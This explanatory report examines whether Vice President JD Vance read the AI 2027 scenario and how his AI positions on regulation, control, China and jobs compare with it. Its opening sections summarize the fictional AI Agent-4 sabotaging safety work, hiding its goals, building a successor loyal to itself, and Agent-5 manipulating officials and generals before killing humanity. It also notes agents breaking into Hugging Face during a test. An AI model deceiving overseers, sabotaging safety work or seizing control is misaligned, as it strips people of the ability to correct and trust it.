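# US political leaders' engagement with the AI 2027 scenario

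## What AI 2027 says and the part it gives to American officials

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) development written as a story and published online on 3 April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and then either escape human control or leave a small group of people with enormous power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). This section describes what the scenario says, before the report considers whether the public record shows that reading it changed any position or policy in Washington.

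The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported that he left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. At OpenAI he wrote internal reports on how a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) might unfold. AGI means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, though people use the term loosely. Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the scenario, which is funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. His co-author Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and another, Romeo Dean, was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it livelier. Thomas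 Larsen already had some knowledge of Washington because he had run the Center for AI Policy, a group that advises policymakers in both parties, as Alexander mentions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped it and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations in which participants act as governments, companies or AI systems) and on comments from over 100 people. The part that runs through 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. After that, AI systems in the story speed up their own development, and the authors are less confident. "Much of this is guesswork," Kokotajlo and colleagues write in the introduction to the print edition.

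### The plot up to October 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, and DeepCent, its invented Chinese competitor. OpenBrain plans to build AI that helps with AI research, use it to build a better AI, and repeat. AI 2027 expresses the effect as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which means discovering better training methods rather than buying more chips. With a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes a week and a half's worth of such progress in a week. By September 2027 it makes about a year's worth in a week. This kind of runaway acceleration is usually called an intelligence explosion.

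| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Multiplier | What the White House and Pentagon learn | What Congress and the public learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | OpenBrain's assurance that the model will refuse malicious requests | OpenBrain releases Agent-1 |
| January to February 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | About 50 officials know its full abilities | No release; the company keeps the model in-house |
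| March to May 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | The President and his advisers see an early version | News of the new models spreads slowly |
| June to August 2027 | Agent-3 | 10, then 25 | AI systems now dominate AI research | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini |
| September to October 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Researchers present the case that Agent-4 is misaligned | The same case, from a leak to the *New York Times* |

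In the scenario, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of the AI model Agent-2 in February 2027. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The theft takes under two hours and relies on an insider's credentials. From then on, American and Chinese officials treat AI as an arms race, and American officials weigh every later argument for caution against the size of the US lead.

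The other turn in the plot is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. OpenBrain has a written specification of how its models should behave but cannot check whether training has instilled it. Training rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at hard tasks and for looking honest, because graders can verify honesty only on a narrow range of questions. Agent-4 ends up caring about research success and treating everything else as a nuisance, and it sets out to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's researchers find hints of this but no proof. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its work on some safety tasks improves, as if it had been sabotaging them, and probes of its internal activity flag thoughts of deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but company leaders answer that DeepCent is only two months behind.

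In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the press. Amid the outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. At this point, the reader chooses an ending on the website.

### The two endings

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 against continuing in the slowdown ending, so two members' votes decide which ending occurs.

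After the vote to continue, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect its own interests. Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials, and by 2028 it is a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about the United States. The two countries then sign a peace agreement that secretly serves only the AIs. In mid-2030 the AI that both countries adopted under the agreement kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

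After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is weaker but reasons in English that people can read. More capable successors follow, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and a treaty with China comes that July. By 2030 there is a world government with United Nations branding and obvious American control. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the group's later work on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarize the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Their summary is a little darker than the scenario, in which the committee might still return power to elected institutions. Kokotajlo and colleagues call both possibilities plausible.

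### The officials in the story

AI 2027 gives the President no name or party. He is better informed than almost anyone outside OpenBrain, but he usually reacts late. The company briefs the executive branch because only the executive branch could stop it. In February 2027 a staffer's memo sets out his options, from business as usual to nationalization, and his advisers, who are technology executives, talk him out of anything drastic. He adds security requirements to a contract, too late to prevent the theft, and then authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent that do little damage. By August he worries that the AI systems may be flattering him as politicians do, but OpenBrain tells him they are fully obedient.

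That month his administration makes contingency plans to seize rival companies' data centers under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, and hand them to OpenBrain. A much smaller group plans for an AI going rogue. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but Chinese overtures produce no agreement. In the race ending, the President later passes up a Chinese offer of major concessions after OpenBrain's leaders ask why America should stop when it is winning. In the slowdown ending, he uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies, takes a seat on the Oversight Committee and asks Safer-3 for advice on geopolitics. When Safer-3 presents a choice between racing China and making a deal, he chooses to race. The pause that gives this ending its name delays OpenBrain by only a few months.

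The Pentagon, an early customer of OpenBrain, expands its contracts with the company in late 2026. A few months later it values Agent-2 as a hacking weapon because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. In August 2027 the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to bomb Chinese data centers. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, gets less attention. Defense officials fear a rogue AI mainly because it might ally with a foreign power. In the race ending, the AI system that is deceiving the generals advises them to take humans out of the loop, and they overcome their reluctance to do so.

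In AI 2027, the Vice President appears only in the slowdown ending, where he is a candidate for President in March 2028. By then AI is the public's top concern and deeply unpopular, so he campaigns on the administration's record of keeping OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence, not on its record of pushing AI forward. He trails badly in March, gains over the summer as the treaty takes shape, leads by five points in September and wins easily in November. When voters at town halls ask who controls the AI systems, he alludes to a group of experts without giving details. When his opponent demands control by Congress, he replies that Congress would be too slow. AI 2027 does not present this as admirable, but it is the only place where the story ties an official's career to how the public judges the handling of AI. The scenario was online more than three years before the real 2028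 election.

Congress fares worst in AI 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that neither Congress nor the courts can restrain OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and "too out of the loop." In the same notes, they count the officials who know what Agent-2 can do as 15 in the White House, 10 each in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 at the AI Safety Institute, with no legislators among them. Members of Congress learn of Agent-4 at the same time as the press. They issue subpoenas, and many call stopping AI their top priority, but the Oversight Committee holds the deciding vote, and the text mentions no legislators on it. In the race ending, the most powerful members of Congress get access to Agent-5 in December 2027, and it starts trading favors among them. In the slowdown ending,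 Congress passes relief payments for displaced workers. Its best chance comes late and depends on luck. If the Oversight Committee splits, a member might alert Congress, which could then demand a share of control.

### A prediction, not a program

The authors say more than once that they are not recommending any of this. Their aim is "predictive accuracy," and in a note Kokotajlo and colleagues add that they hope the events do not happen. On a podcast from Lawfare, a national security law publication, Kokotajlo said that each step in the story was the team's best guess at what would most likely happen next. Lifland was more guarded in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that a specific guess can be worth making even if it is unlikely. At publication, they thought the year in the title was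 the single most likely one, though it was not the midpoint of their estimates, and they have since revised their dates. They also offered critics money, from $100 for finding an error to $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

The disclaimer also covers the hopeful slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and they reject many of the choices in it, though they say voting to slow down is better than voting to race. They published their own proposals separately, in Plan A, in July 2026. AI 2027 has no list of demands, so nobody can test its influence by comparing a bill with one. Readers could take from it a picture of how things might go wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51* concluded from the plot that politics as well as technology drives the risk, a lesson compatible with many policies.

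### What counts as evidence of an encounter

Five kinds of evidence could connect a politician to the scenario, and they prove different things.

- A claim to have read it is strongest in the politician's own words and weaker when a journalist or one of the authors makes it for him. It leaves open how much he read and whether he agreed.
- A direct mention is a statement that names AI 2027 or identifies it unmistakably. It shows that the speaker knows of the work. People can mention a text they know only from a summary.
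- A meeting puts an official or a staff member in a room with the authors, for a briefing or a tabletop exercise. It shows access, and says nothing by itself about persuasion.
- A citation in an official document, such as a hearing record or a committee report, shows that someone in the office thought the work worth citing. That person may be a witness or an aide and not the politician.
- An act that cites it is a bill, vote, order or negotiating position for which the responsible official gives the scenario as a reason. This is the closest thing to evidence of influence, although politicians also cite works that support what they had already decided.

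A shared concern differs from all of these because it states an idea found in AI 2027 without referring to the scenario. Suppose a senator warns that companies will soon have a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." The phrase appears in the scenario's entry for June 2027, but AI 2027 takes it from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and credits him in a footnote. The senator could have picked it up from Amodei, a newspaper, an aide or AI 2027, and a listener couldn't tell which from the warning alone.

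## The Vice President's statement that he had read it

In May 2025 JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times* and host of its podcast *Interesting Times*, that he had read a paper by one of Douthat's recent guests. The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo. Vance's remark was nineteen words long, didn't name the paper and broke off mid-sentence. People have inferred from it that the paper was AI 2027, that Vance understood its argument about losing control of AI, and that reading it changed his mind. Only the first inference has strong support.

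### Two interviews in one week

Interesting Times released *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) on 15 May, exactly six weeks after AI 2027 went online. In the episode, Douthat and Kokotajlo discussed the scenario, starting with its consequences for employment and reaching robot plumbers and electricians about ten minutes in. The podcast's summary describes AI 2027 as a series of predictions and warnings about risks ranging from a transformed economy to armies of robots.

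Douthat and Vance were both in Rome that weekend for the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV, and Catholic News Agency (2025) reported that they spoke during the visit. The interview took place at the embassy the day after the Mass. Vance mentioned in passing that he had spoken to the Pope that day about technology's effect on how people deal with one another. *Interesting Times* released the interview on 21 May. AI was a small part of it, and the episode notice on RealClearReligion (2025) lists deportations, the backlash against tariffs and Vance's faith, but not AI.

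The Kokotajlo interview gave Vance an occasion to mention the paper, but he may not have discovered it that way, since he told Douthat that he had not listened to the episode. Aides preparing him for the program may have looked up its latest guest and given him the paper, which would have left him about four days to read it. He may equally well have read it in April and recognized the author later. His words fit both accounts, and he did not say who gave him the paper, when he read it or how much he finished.

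### What he said about AI in Rome

*AI #117*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter published the same week, reproduces the passage on AI at length. *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, an essay in the policy newsletter Slow Boring, quotes some of the same answers. The two versions are nearly identical, but in one Vance recalls predictions of "commiseration" among bank tellers, and in the other "immiseration."

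Douthat started with work rather than existential risk (the danger that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity), which he said he did not want to talk about. He asked how people would respond to "a sense of their own obsolescence," and Vance answered that new technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. Forecasters in the 1970s expected the cash machine to put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but Vance said there are more tellers now than there were then. Slow Boring replied that teller employment peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. Vance also expected truck drivers to get more sleep, safer work and higher wages, and he described the pace of change as "relatively slow."

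The effects outside the economy bothered him more. He spoke longest about dating and loneliness, and about teenagers who might come to prefer a chatbot that gives them a rush of dopamine over a person with wants and needs. Turning to defense and security, he said that people could wake up very soon in a world without cybersecurity, where no bank account is safe and where AI-driven trouble in space has left communications hostile or useless. He said this worried him, then added, unprompted, the remark that made the interview famous among people who follow AI: "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." When he began to say that he had not listened to the podcast, Douthat interrupted, "If you read the paper, you got the gist."

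Vance did not finish the sentence. He may have been about to praise the paper, dismiss it or change the subject. Douthat was already asking his last question about AI, which was whether the US government was "capable" of taking a pause if AI seemed "to be getting out of control in some way." He excluded "the ultimate Skynet scenario," a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and had started to bring up the arms race when Vance answered.

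"I don't know. That's a good question," Vance said. He then explained why he did not know. If the United States took a pause, China might not, "and then we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.?" (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China.)

He ended by saying that helping people through the changes AI will bring was one of the most valuable things Pope Leo could do, for the world as well as for the Church. "The American government is not equipped to provide moral leadership," he said, then immediately softened this to full-scale moral leadership. He thought the Church was equipped to provide it, and he did not propose a rule, an agency or a treaty.

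### Which paper it was

Vance identified the paper by its author, whom he described as having appeared on Douthat's show. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo there about AI 2027 days earlier, and he accepted the reference without asking which paper Vance meant. A listener who knew the show could hardly have thought Vance meant another paper, so the remark counts as a direct mention even though he did not give the title.

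It remains unclear how much of AI 2027 Vance read. The work is a long story on a website, published alongside technical forecasts, so "paper" describes it only loosely. Only Vance can say whether he read the whole story, one of its endings, a printout or an aide's summary.

Nobody has independently confirmed that Vance read AI 2027, but the way he brought it up makes his statement believable. Douthat had not asked him about Kokotajlo, so Vance was under no pressure to claim knowledge he lacked. Vance also said that he had skipped the Kokotajlo episode, which he would not have done if he were trying to please Douthat by showing that he follows the show.

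### How the claim hardened

Vance did not give the title of what he had read, but other people identified it as AI 2027. Within days, Mowshowitz told his readers that Vance had "talked about reading AI 2027" and said this was a pleasant surprise. He put the news under the heading "Write That Essay," next to the claim that Ivanka Trump had read *Situational Awareness*, an earlier long essay about the approach of AGI. He also quoted Patrick McKenzie, a writer on technology and finance, who called it another win for the strategy of publishing essays. McKenzie argued that senior politicians and their staff will read something in any case, and that a careful essay is better than whatever would replace it.

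Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, regards AI 2027 as fiction and cited Vance's interest to show how seriously people were taking it. The subtitle of his article *The “AI 2027” Scenario* states that Vance had read it, while the text says, more accurately, that he "claims to have read it." Marcus later wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vance had name-checked the scenario, but in Rome Vance mentioned neither it nor Kokotajlo by name.

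The most cautious version appeared about eight months after the interview, in a January 2026 Guardian article that the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. It reported that Vance "appeared to reference AI 2027" while discussing the arms race with China. This wording is oddly tentative about which paper he meant, the best-supported part of the claim, and the article does not mention that Vance said he had read it. The article also slightly changes the context of the remark, since Vance mentioned the paper just after talking about cybersecurity and space, and brought up China only when Douthat asked about a pause.

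By the summer of 2026, writers had stopped qualifying the claim. When the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July, Axios reported that Vance had read the group's earlier scenario. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo recorded at the end of that month, wrote that millions had read it, "including US Vice President Vance." The same sentence appears on the podcast's page, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, so the two should be counted as one claim. Neither that sentence nor the one in Axios cites a second statement by Vance or confirmation from an aide. Writers on both sides had something to gain from leaving out the qualification, since it made the scenario look more important to its supporters and its popularity more alarming to Marcus. Vance probably did read at least some of it, but the only evidence is a single passing remark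 of his own.

### Whether he took in the argument about losing control

A reader of AI 2027 may remember mainly the Chinese theft and the arms race, or mainly the argument about loss of control. That argument doesn't require a foreign enemy, since the AI that escapes in the race ending is American and hides its goals from its makers.

Vance did not describe anything like this. The dangers he listed before mentioning the paper were security failures: hacked bank accounts, broken communications, and interference in space. Some of them overlap with the hacking in AI 2027, but he could as easily have learned of them from an intelligence briefing or a newspaper. The closest he came to misalignment was his worry about chatbots that do not have teenagers' best interests at heart. He meant products built to hook their users, and he added that even a chatbot that did have teenagers' interests at heart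 could make ordinary company less appealing to them.

The Vice President's remark about enslavement departs from AI 2027's argument. He feared that China would keep developing AI and that Americans would end up living under it. That fear rests on the assumption that whoever builds the most powerful system will control it, but in the scenario's race ending, neither country controls its AI. A reader fully persuaded by the scenario would also have worried about an American victory.

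There are reasons not to hold this against him. Douthat steered the conversation away from existential risk at the start and away from Skynet at the end, so he never asked Vance about the outcome that AI 2027 warns of most strongly. When Douthat supposed that AI might be getting out of control, Vance treated it as a situation a government might have to deal with, and did not call the idea silly or ask what he meant. That response is consistent with having understood the scenario, but also with politeness toward a host who had interviewed its author the week before. Vance could also have understood the argument well and left it out of a thirty-second answer.

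Vance gave no sign of which parts of AI 2027 he knew, which matters because the website offers a choice of endings. A reader who stopped at that choice would not have seen what follows the vote to continue. One who chose only the slowdown ending would have seen the United States come out ahead and a vice president win an election.

### The argument over the pause

Readers who follow AI soon disagreed about what Vance's answer to Douthat's last question showed. In an online debate about the scenario, one critic took it as proof that AI 2027 had failed. If AI 2027 was meant to get the White House to consider a pause seriously, the critic argued, Vance's reply was the opposite of the intended response, because he treated a pause as something that might lose America the race. The critic blamed the writing. AI 2027 is presented as a prediction rather than a recommendation, but in the critic's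 view people take it as a recommendation anyway, and mostly as a warning about China. The critic argued that the arms race drives the plot and the thriller scenes distract from the material on safety. Only the American AI ever turns out to be trustworthy, so making AI safe and beating China look like the same goal.

A defender of the scenario called this uncharitable, arguing that American policymakers have spent more than a decade thinking about competition with China and usually respond to any new technology by insisting that the United States must lead in it. They tend to think of AI the way they think of drones. The defender said that a vice president who talks about a pause without rejecting it has therefore moved a long way, and that it is reasonable to ask whether China would also pause. The critic was not persuaded, arguing that politicians offered a choice between pausing and beating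 China will choose to beat China every time, and that anyone who wanted to turn them against regulation would present the choice in exactly those terms.

Both the defender and the critic read more into Vance's answer than it contains. Douthat mentioned a pause as a conceivable option, though the defender credited Vance with it. The critic faulted Vance for turning to the arms race, which Douthat had already started to bring up and had attributed to reasons Vance had given earlier. Vance himself added the doubt about whether China would stop and the image of enslavement.

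Both sides also overlooked that Douthat asked whether the government was capable of pausing, not whether it should pause or whether Vance would support a pause. Vance's "I don't know" was therefore mainly about what the government could do. He then cited the race with China as part of the difficulty, but he did not say that a pause would be wrong. Mowshowitz summarized Vance's position as being willing to pause if it was necessary and China did the same, and thought this a better opening bid than he had expected. That summary is generous, because although Vance's worry applies only if China continues, which leaves room for a joint pause, he did not say that he wanted or would support one, or that anyone should propose one to Beijing.

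AI 2027 addresses the Vice President's question about what happens if China does not pause. In the slowdown ending, the United States stops first and alone, while China continues and ends up with an AI it does not control. One participant in the debate argued from this that the critic had misread the plot, since the decision that matters is whether the American committee slows down, whatever China does. That argument is a better reply to the critic's account of the story than to the critic's point about readers. If the Vice President finished the scenario and still asked his question, he either missed its answer or was not convinced by it.

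### Whether it changed his mind

Vance did not say that his views had changed after reading the paper, and Douthat did not ask. Any claim that AI 2027 changed his mind therefore rests on comparing his remarks in Rome with what the scenario would have led him to say.

Vance's economic forecast differed from that of AI 2027, which he had apparently read. The scenario describes rapid job losses, while Vance expected slow change and better-rested truck drivers. Mowshowitz found the trucking forecast hard to take seriously, because self-driving trucks will need fewer drivers. Slow Boring interpreted Vance's remarks as a pitch to technology investors who fear that worried voters will bring on regulation. It added that if the subject were trade, Vance would mock anyone who answered a question about lost jobs by pointing to productivity. Neither writer took his remarks as a sign that he had just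 adopted the scenario's timeline.

He sounded more alarmed about security. His words "very soon," about the collapse of cybersecurity, come closest in the interview to the scenario's sense of speed, and he mentioned the paper immediately afterward. He may have taken the urgency from AI 2027, or he may already have been worried and cited the paper because it matched his view.

Even unimpressed commentators gave the Vice President some credit. Slow Boring conceded that he was engaging with AI in a way that President Trump and most Democrats were not. Mowshowitz thought he seemed to be reciting during the first half of the discussion and speaking for himself once he reached the social effects. These are judgments about his effort and sincerity, and they do not show whether a particular document influenced him.

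Vance's public positions before and after the interview do not suggest that reading AI 2027 changed his views. Three months before the interview, he warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, as Adamson and Madhani reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (2025). In September 2026 he said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life, according to Arvinte's *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (2026). However, Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) found him slightly more skeptical of the AI companies than Trump was.

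## Vance's stated positions on AI before and after

Vance had been speaking publicly about AI for at least ten months when he told Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Three of his earlier statements, a Senate remark from July 2024 and speeches in February and March 2025, predate the scenario, so it cannot be their source. He talked about AI often from May 2026, most of all in September. His positions on the four questions below changed less than his language did.

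| Question | Before AI 2027 | In 2026 | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Safety rules may protect big companies (2024); excessive rules could kill the industry (2025) | Companies that ask for rules are suspect; existing law first, new rules if it fails (September) | Little |
| Loss of control | Only that safety cannot be ignored altogether | People must control AI; a "Skynet" takeover will not happen (September) | He addresses the subject and dismisses the worst case |
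| China | America must lead and guard its technology | America must win the race (May) | Nothing on substance |
| Jobs | AI will raise wages and not replace people | AI will not take every job, but its owners may take most of the gains (from July) | The most |

The dated remarks leave a one-year gap after the Rome interview, and a change that appears in 2026 could have happened at any time during it. Vance's interview with the radio host Glenn Beck may fall in that gap, but The Blaze's *Full pedal to the metal* dates it only to a "Thursday" during his vice presidency. He may have given it before or after reading AI 2027, so it cannot be used as evidence of a change.

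### Regulation

Four days before Donald Trump chose him as his running mate in 2024, Vance explained at a Senate hearing why he distrusted executives who asked for AI rules. Nicholas Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, quoted his remarks. Vance said the heads of large companies come to Congress warning of terrible dangers and ask it to regulate quickly. He worried that a law passed "under duress from the current incumbents" would benefit those companies at the expense of consumers, a result usually called regulatory capture. GZERO Media also reported his claim that technology companies emphasize existential risk as a lobbying tactic.

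Vance supported some forms of government action. He had called for the breakup of Google, and he thought that Lina Khan, who enforced antitrust law under President Biden, was "doing a pretty good job." This was consistent with his opposition to rules that he thought large companies wanted, since those companies feared antitrust enforcement, though reporters saw a contradiction.

Vance's Paris speech of February 2025 is best known for its attack on excessive regulation. In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, pointed out that Vance also said safety could not be thrown entirely to the side. Brundage inferred that Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, though he admitted he was reading between the lines.

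Fifteen months later, at a White House briefing on 19 May, a reporter asked Vance whether the government should make companies submit new AI models for review. Vance did not answer yes or no. He said that Trump wanted the country to be "pro-innovation," that the technology "does have some downsides," and that the administration believed it had struck the right balance, according to The Dialog's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

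Pressure on Vance's position grew in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for restraint. Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry had to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the call. Vance told reporters that it felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse," as Sunil reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). In a *New York Post* interview summarized by Arvinte, he repeated his 2024 argument almost unchanged, asking whether the companies wanted rules that would shield them from antitrust law and saying he would oppose anything resembling a cartel.

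Vance's view of the motives behind AI warnings softened. In 2024 he had attributed such warnings to the pursuit of commercial advantage. On the *All-In* podcast, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*, he said he had read everything Amodei had said over the previous couple of weeks, and that people he knew had told him Amodei was earnest and was not seeking regulatory capture. He now allowed that a chief executive might believe the warnings, but he still rejected the remedy.

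After a White House meeting with technology leaders on 29 September, Vance said that competition and existing product liability law should come first, and that if they fail, the government can "build it out from there." IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) also reports him saying that careful, deliberate regulation can make people safer. He was more explicit than he had been in Paris about when he would accept new rules, but the position is close to the one Brundage had inferred there. In an NBC interview a few days later, he compared the alarm about AI with the coronavirus pandemic, called the risks real and said that developers bore the main responsibility, according to 72news.ru's Russian summary, *Вэнс сравнил ажиотаж вокруг ИИ с пандемией коронавируса* (2026).

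After the November 2026 midterm elections, Vance told students at Samford University in Alabama that Congress should pass a law to protect free speech from AI-driven censorship. Only the request for a law was new, since he had already raised the concern in his Paris speech. Brundage listed among that speech's themes a worry that large companies and authoritarian governments would impose their values through AI, and *JD Vance Unveils America’s AI Doctrine* (Soliman, 2025) identified the same theme. The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* was therefore mistaken in describing the Samford position as apparently his first favorable stance on free speech in the AI era.

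### Loss of control

On the Paris trip, Vance compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, a hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The comparison treats AI as a tool that does what its owner wants, whereas AI 2027 describes the danger of an AI, Agent-4, that does not. A month later, in his American Dynamism speech (recording on Dailymotion), he recalled telling the summit that "we shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence." He told reporters nearly the same thing in September 2026, saying, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything."

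By then Vance had begun to talk about human control. Earlier in 2026 he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines," a remark that Axios recalled in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). In the scenario, deceived generals let machines make these decisions. Vance's rule would not stop an AI that hides its aims from acting without permission, because it covers only the decisions that commanders choose to hand over.

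Vance came closest to the scenario's argument in an interview with the conservative broadcaster Steve Deace. In The Blaze's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026), he said that AI tools must remain "subservient to human operators" and that he gets "a little worried" when companies announce that they have lost control of theirs. His solution was to hold those companies accountable. He had been blunter on *All-In*: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Taken literally, that demands more than Amodei's slowdown. But Vance said it as a retort to companies, gave the government no role in enforcing it, and immediately added that if it was already too late to stop, they should build defenses.

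Vance's remarks after the White House meeting suggest the opposite. In Rome, Douthat had set the *Terminator* films aside, but sixteen months later Vance brought them up himself to reject them. He said many Americans imagine Skynet seizing nuclear weapons while robots kill people, and "that's just not gonna happen." He described the real danger as careless developers selling products that hurt people. One could dismiss the films and still find AI 2027 plausible, since its AI wins the trust of officials long before it harms anyone. But Vance told the *New York Post* that he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life, which makes that reading less likely. He added that the steady erosion of privacy worried him much more than robots killing people.

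Vance said at Samford that superintelligence "will be just fine" so long as "we remember that man must be in control of the robots." The people in AI 2027 also know that humans must stay in control, but they fail to keep it. Vance's reported remarks don't address how to tell an obedient system from a deceptive one.

In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" in their documents and public messages, according to the Russian technology site CNews, *Вице-президент США* (2026). Vance was using the official term for all AI rather than the scenario's narrower one, so his use of the word doesn't show that he had absorbed the scenario.

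He also described AI hacking as something people do with a tool. After the White House meeting, he said the newest models "enable hackers to hack into systems" and that the answer was better defensive software. OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that in July 2026 its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Vance may have had this in mind when he told Deace about companies losing control, but he gave no example, and his reported remarks do not mention the break-in.

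### Competition with China

As a senator, Vance called China the biggest threat to the United States, and Welch noted that he used China as a test for almost every other foreign policy question. In his Paris speech, about seven weeks before AI 2027 appeared, he said that AI technologies and computer chips both needed protection from theft and misuse. Brundage took "AI technologies" to include model weights, which Chinese intelligence steals from OpenBrain in the scenario. A reader with those concerns would have found them confirmed in the first half of AI 2027.

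Vance gave his fullest account of the race in the Beck interview. He said the United States was "probably 12 months, maybe two years ahead" and might never regain the advantage if China caught up. He was thinking of next-generation weapons and more accurate missiles, he said, though Beck's listeners might think of AI as a chatbot that helps students write papers. He did not want Americans to arrive on a future battlefield with muskets while the Chinese carried M-16 rifles. He concluded that the country had to go "full pedal to the metal" and could not copy Europe's regulation. Whether he said this before or after reading the scenario, it agrees with his statements from both periods. At the May 2026 briefing he again said that Trump wanted to win the race "against all other countries in the world."

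Vance relied less on the argument about China in September. In Rome, he had doubted a pause because he feared China would carry on. When American executives asked for a slowdown sixteen months later, his quoted replies were about their motives, competition and legal liability. Deace mentioned China in his question, but Vance did not mention it in the reply that The Blaze printed. This is weak evidence of a change, because reporters may have left out his remarks about China.

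On *All-In* he also mocked the idea that the answer to dangerous AI was "a one-world governance structure." After the Rome interview, Mowshowitz believed that Vance would accept a pause if China joined. The *All-In* remark makes that less plausible but still possible, because two governments can make an agreement without creating a world authority. Vance had already heard an offer of global rules at the Paris summit, where, PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* reported, a Chinese vice premier said that Beijing wanted to help write them.

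### Jobs and wealth

In Paris, Vance promised workers "higher wages, better benefits, and safer and more prosperous communities" and said that AI "is not going to replace human beings." Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, quoted both lines with approval. Brundage found the optimism notable but warned that there was no plan to achieve that outcome. In the Rome interview, Vance kept to the same forecast and gave better-rested truck drivers as an example. City Journal called the forecast "tempered optimism."

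By July 2026 Vance was asking who would receive the gains from AI. According to a brief summary by the financial news service Newsquawk, *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates*, he said that if the wealth from AI goes to a small segment of society, "you get communism," and that workers need a seat at the table. He had looked at pro-union legislation but had not pushed any. He said the biggest risk from AI was a "hyper-monopolist" that dominates the field and influences the government.

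In September, Vance told the *New York Post* that the gap in wealth opened by the Industrial Revolution helped fascism and communism rise in Europe. At Samford he went further, saying that robots would not take all the jobs but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, and that the outcome depended on what Americans decided. He still expected people to have work, but had come to doubt his earlier forecast that it would pay better.

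Vance's views overlap most with AI 2027 on concentrated power. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is an extreme monopolist, and even the hopeful ending leaves a small group in charge of everyone else. Vance held some form of this concern before the scenario existed. He wanted to break up Google in 2024, and his remedy for an AI monopoly is still antitrust law.

*J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine*, a profile The Atlantic published in June 2026, found no obvious way that Vance's stated views on AI would translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily, who helps direct Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labor force.

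### Rival explanations

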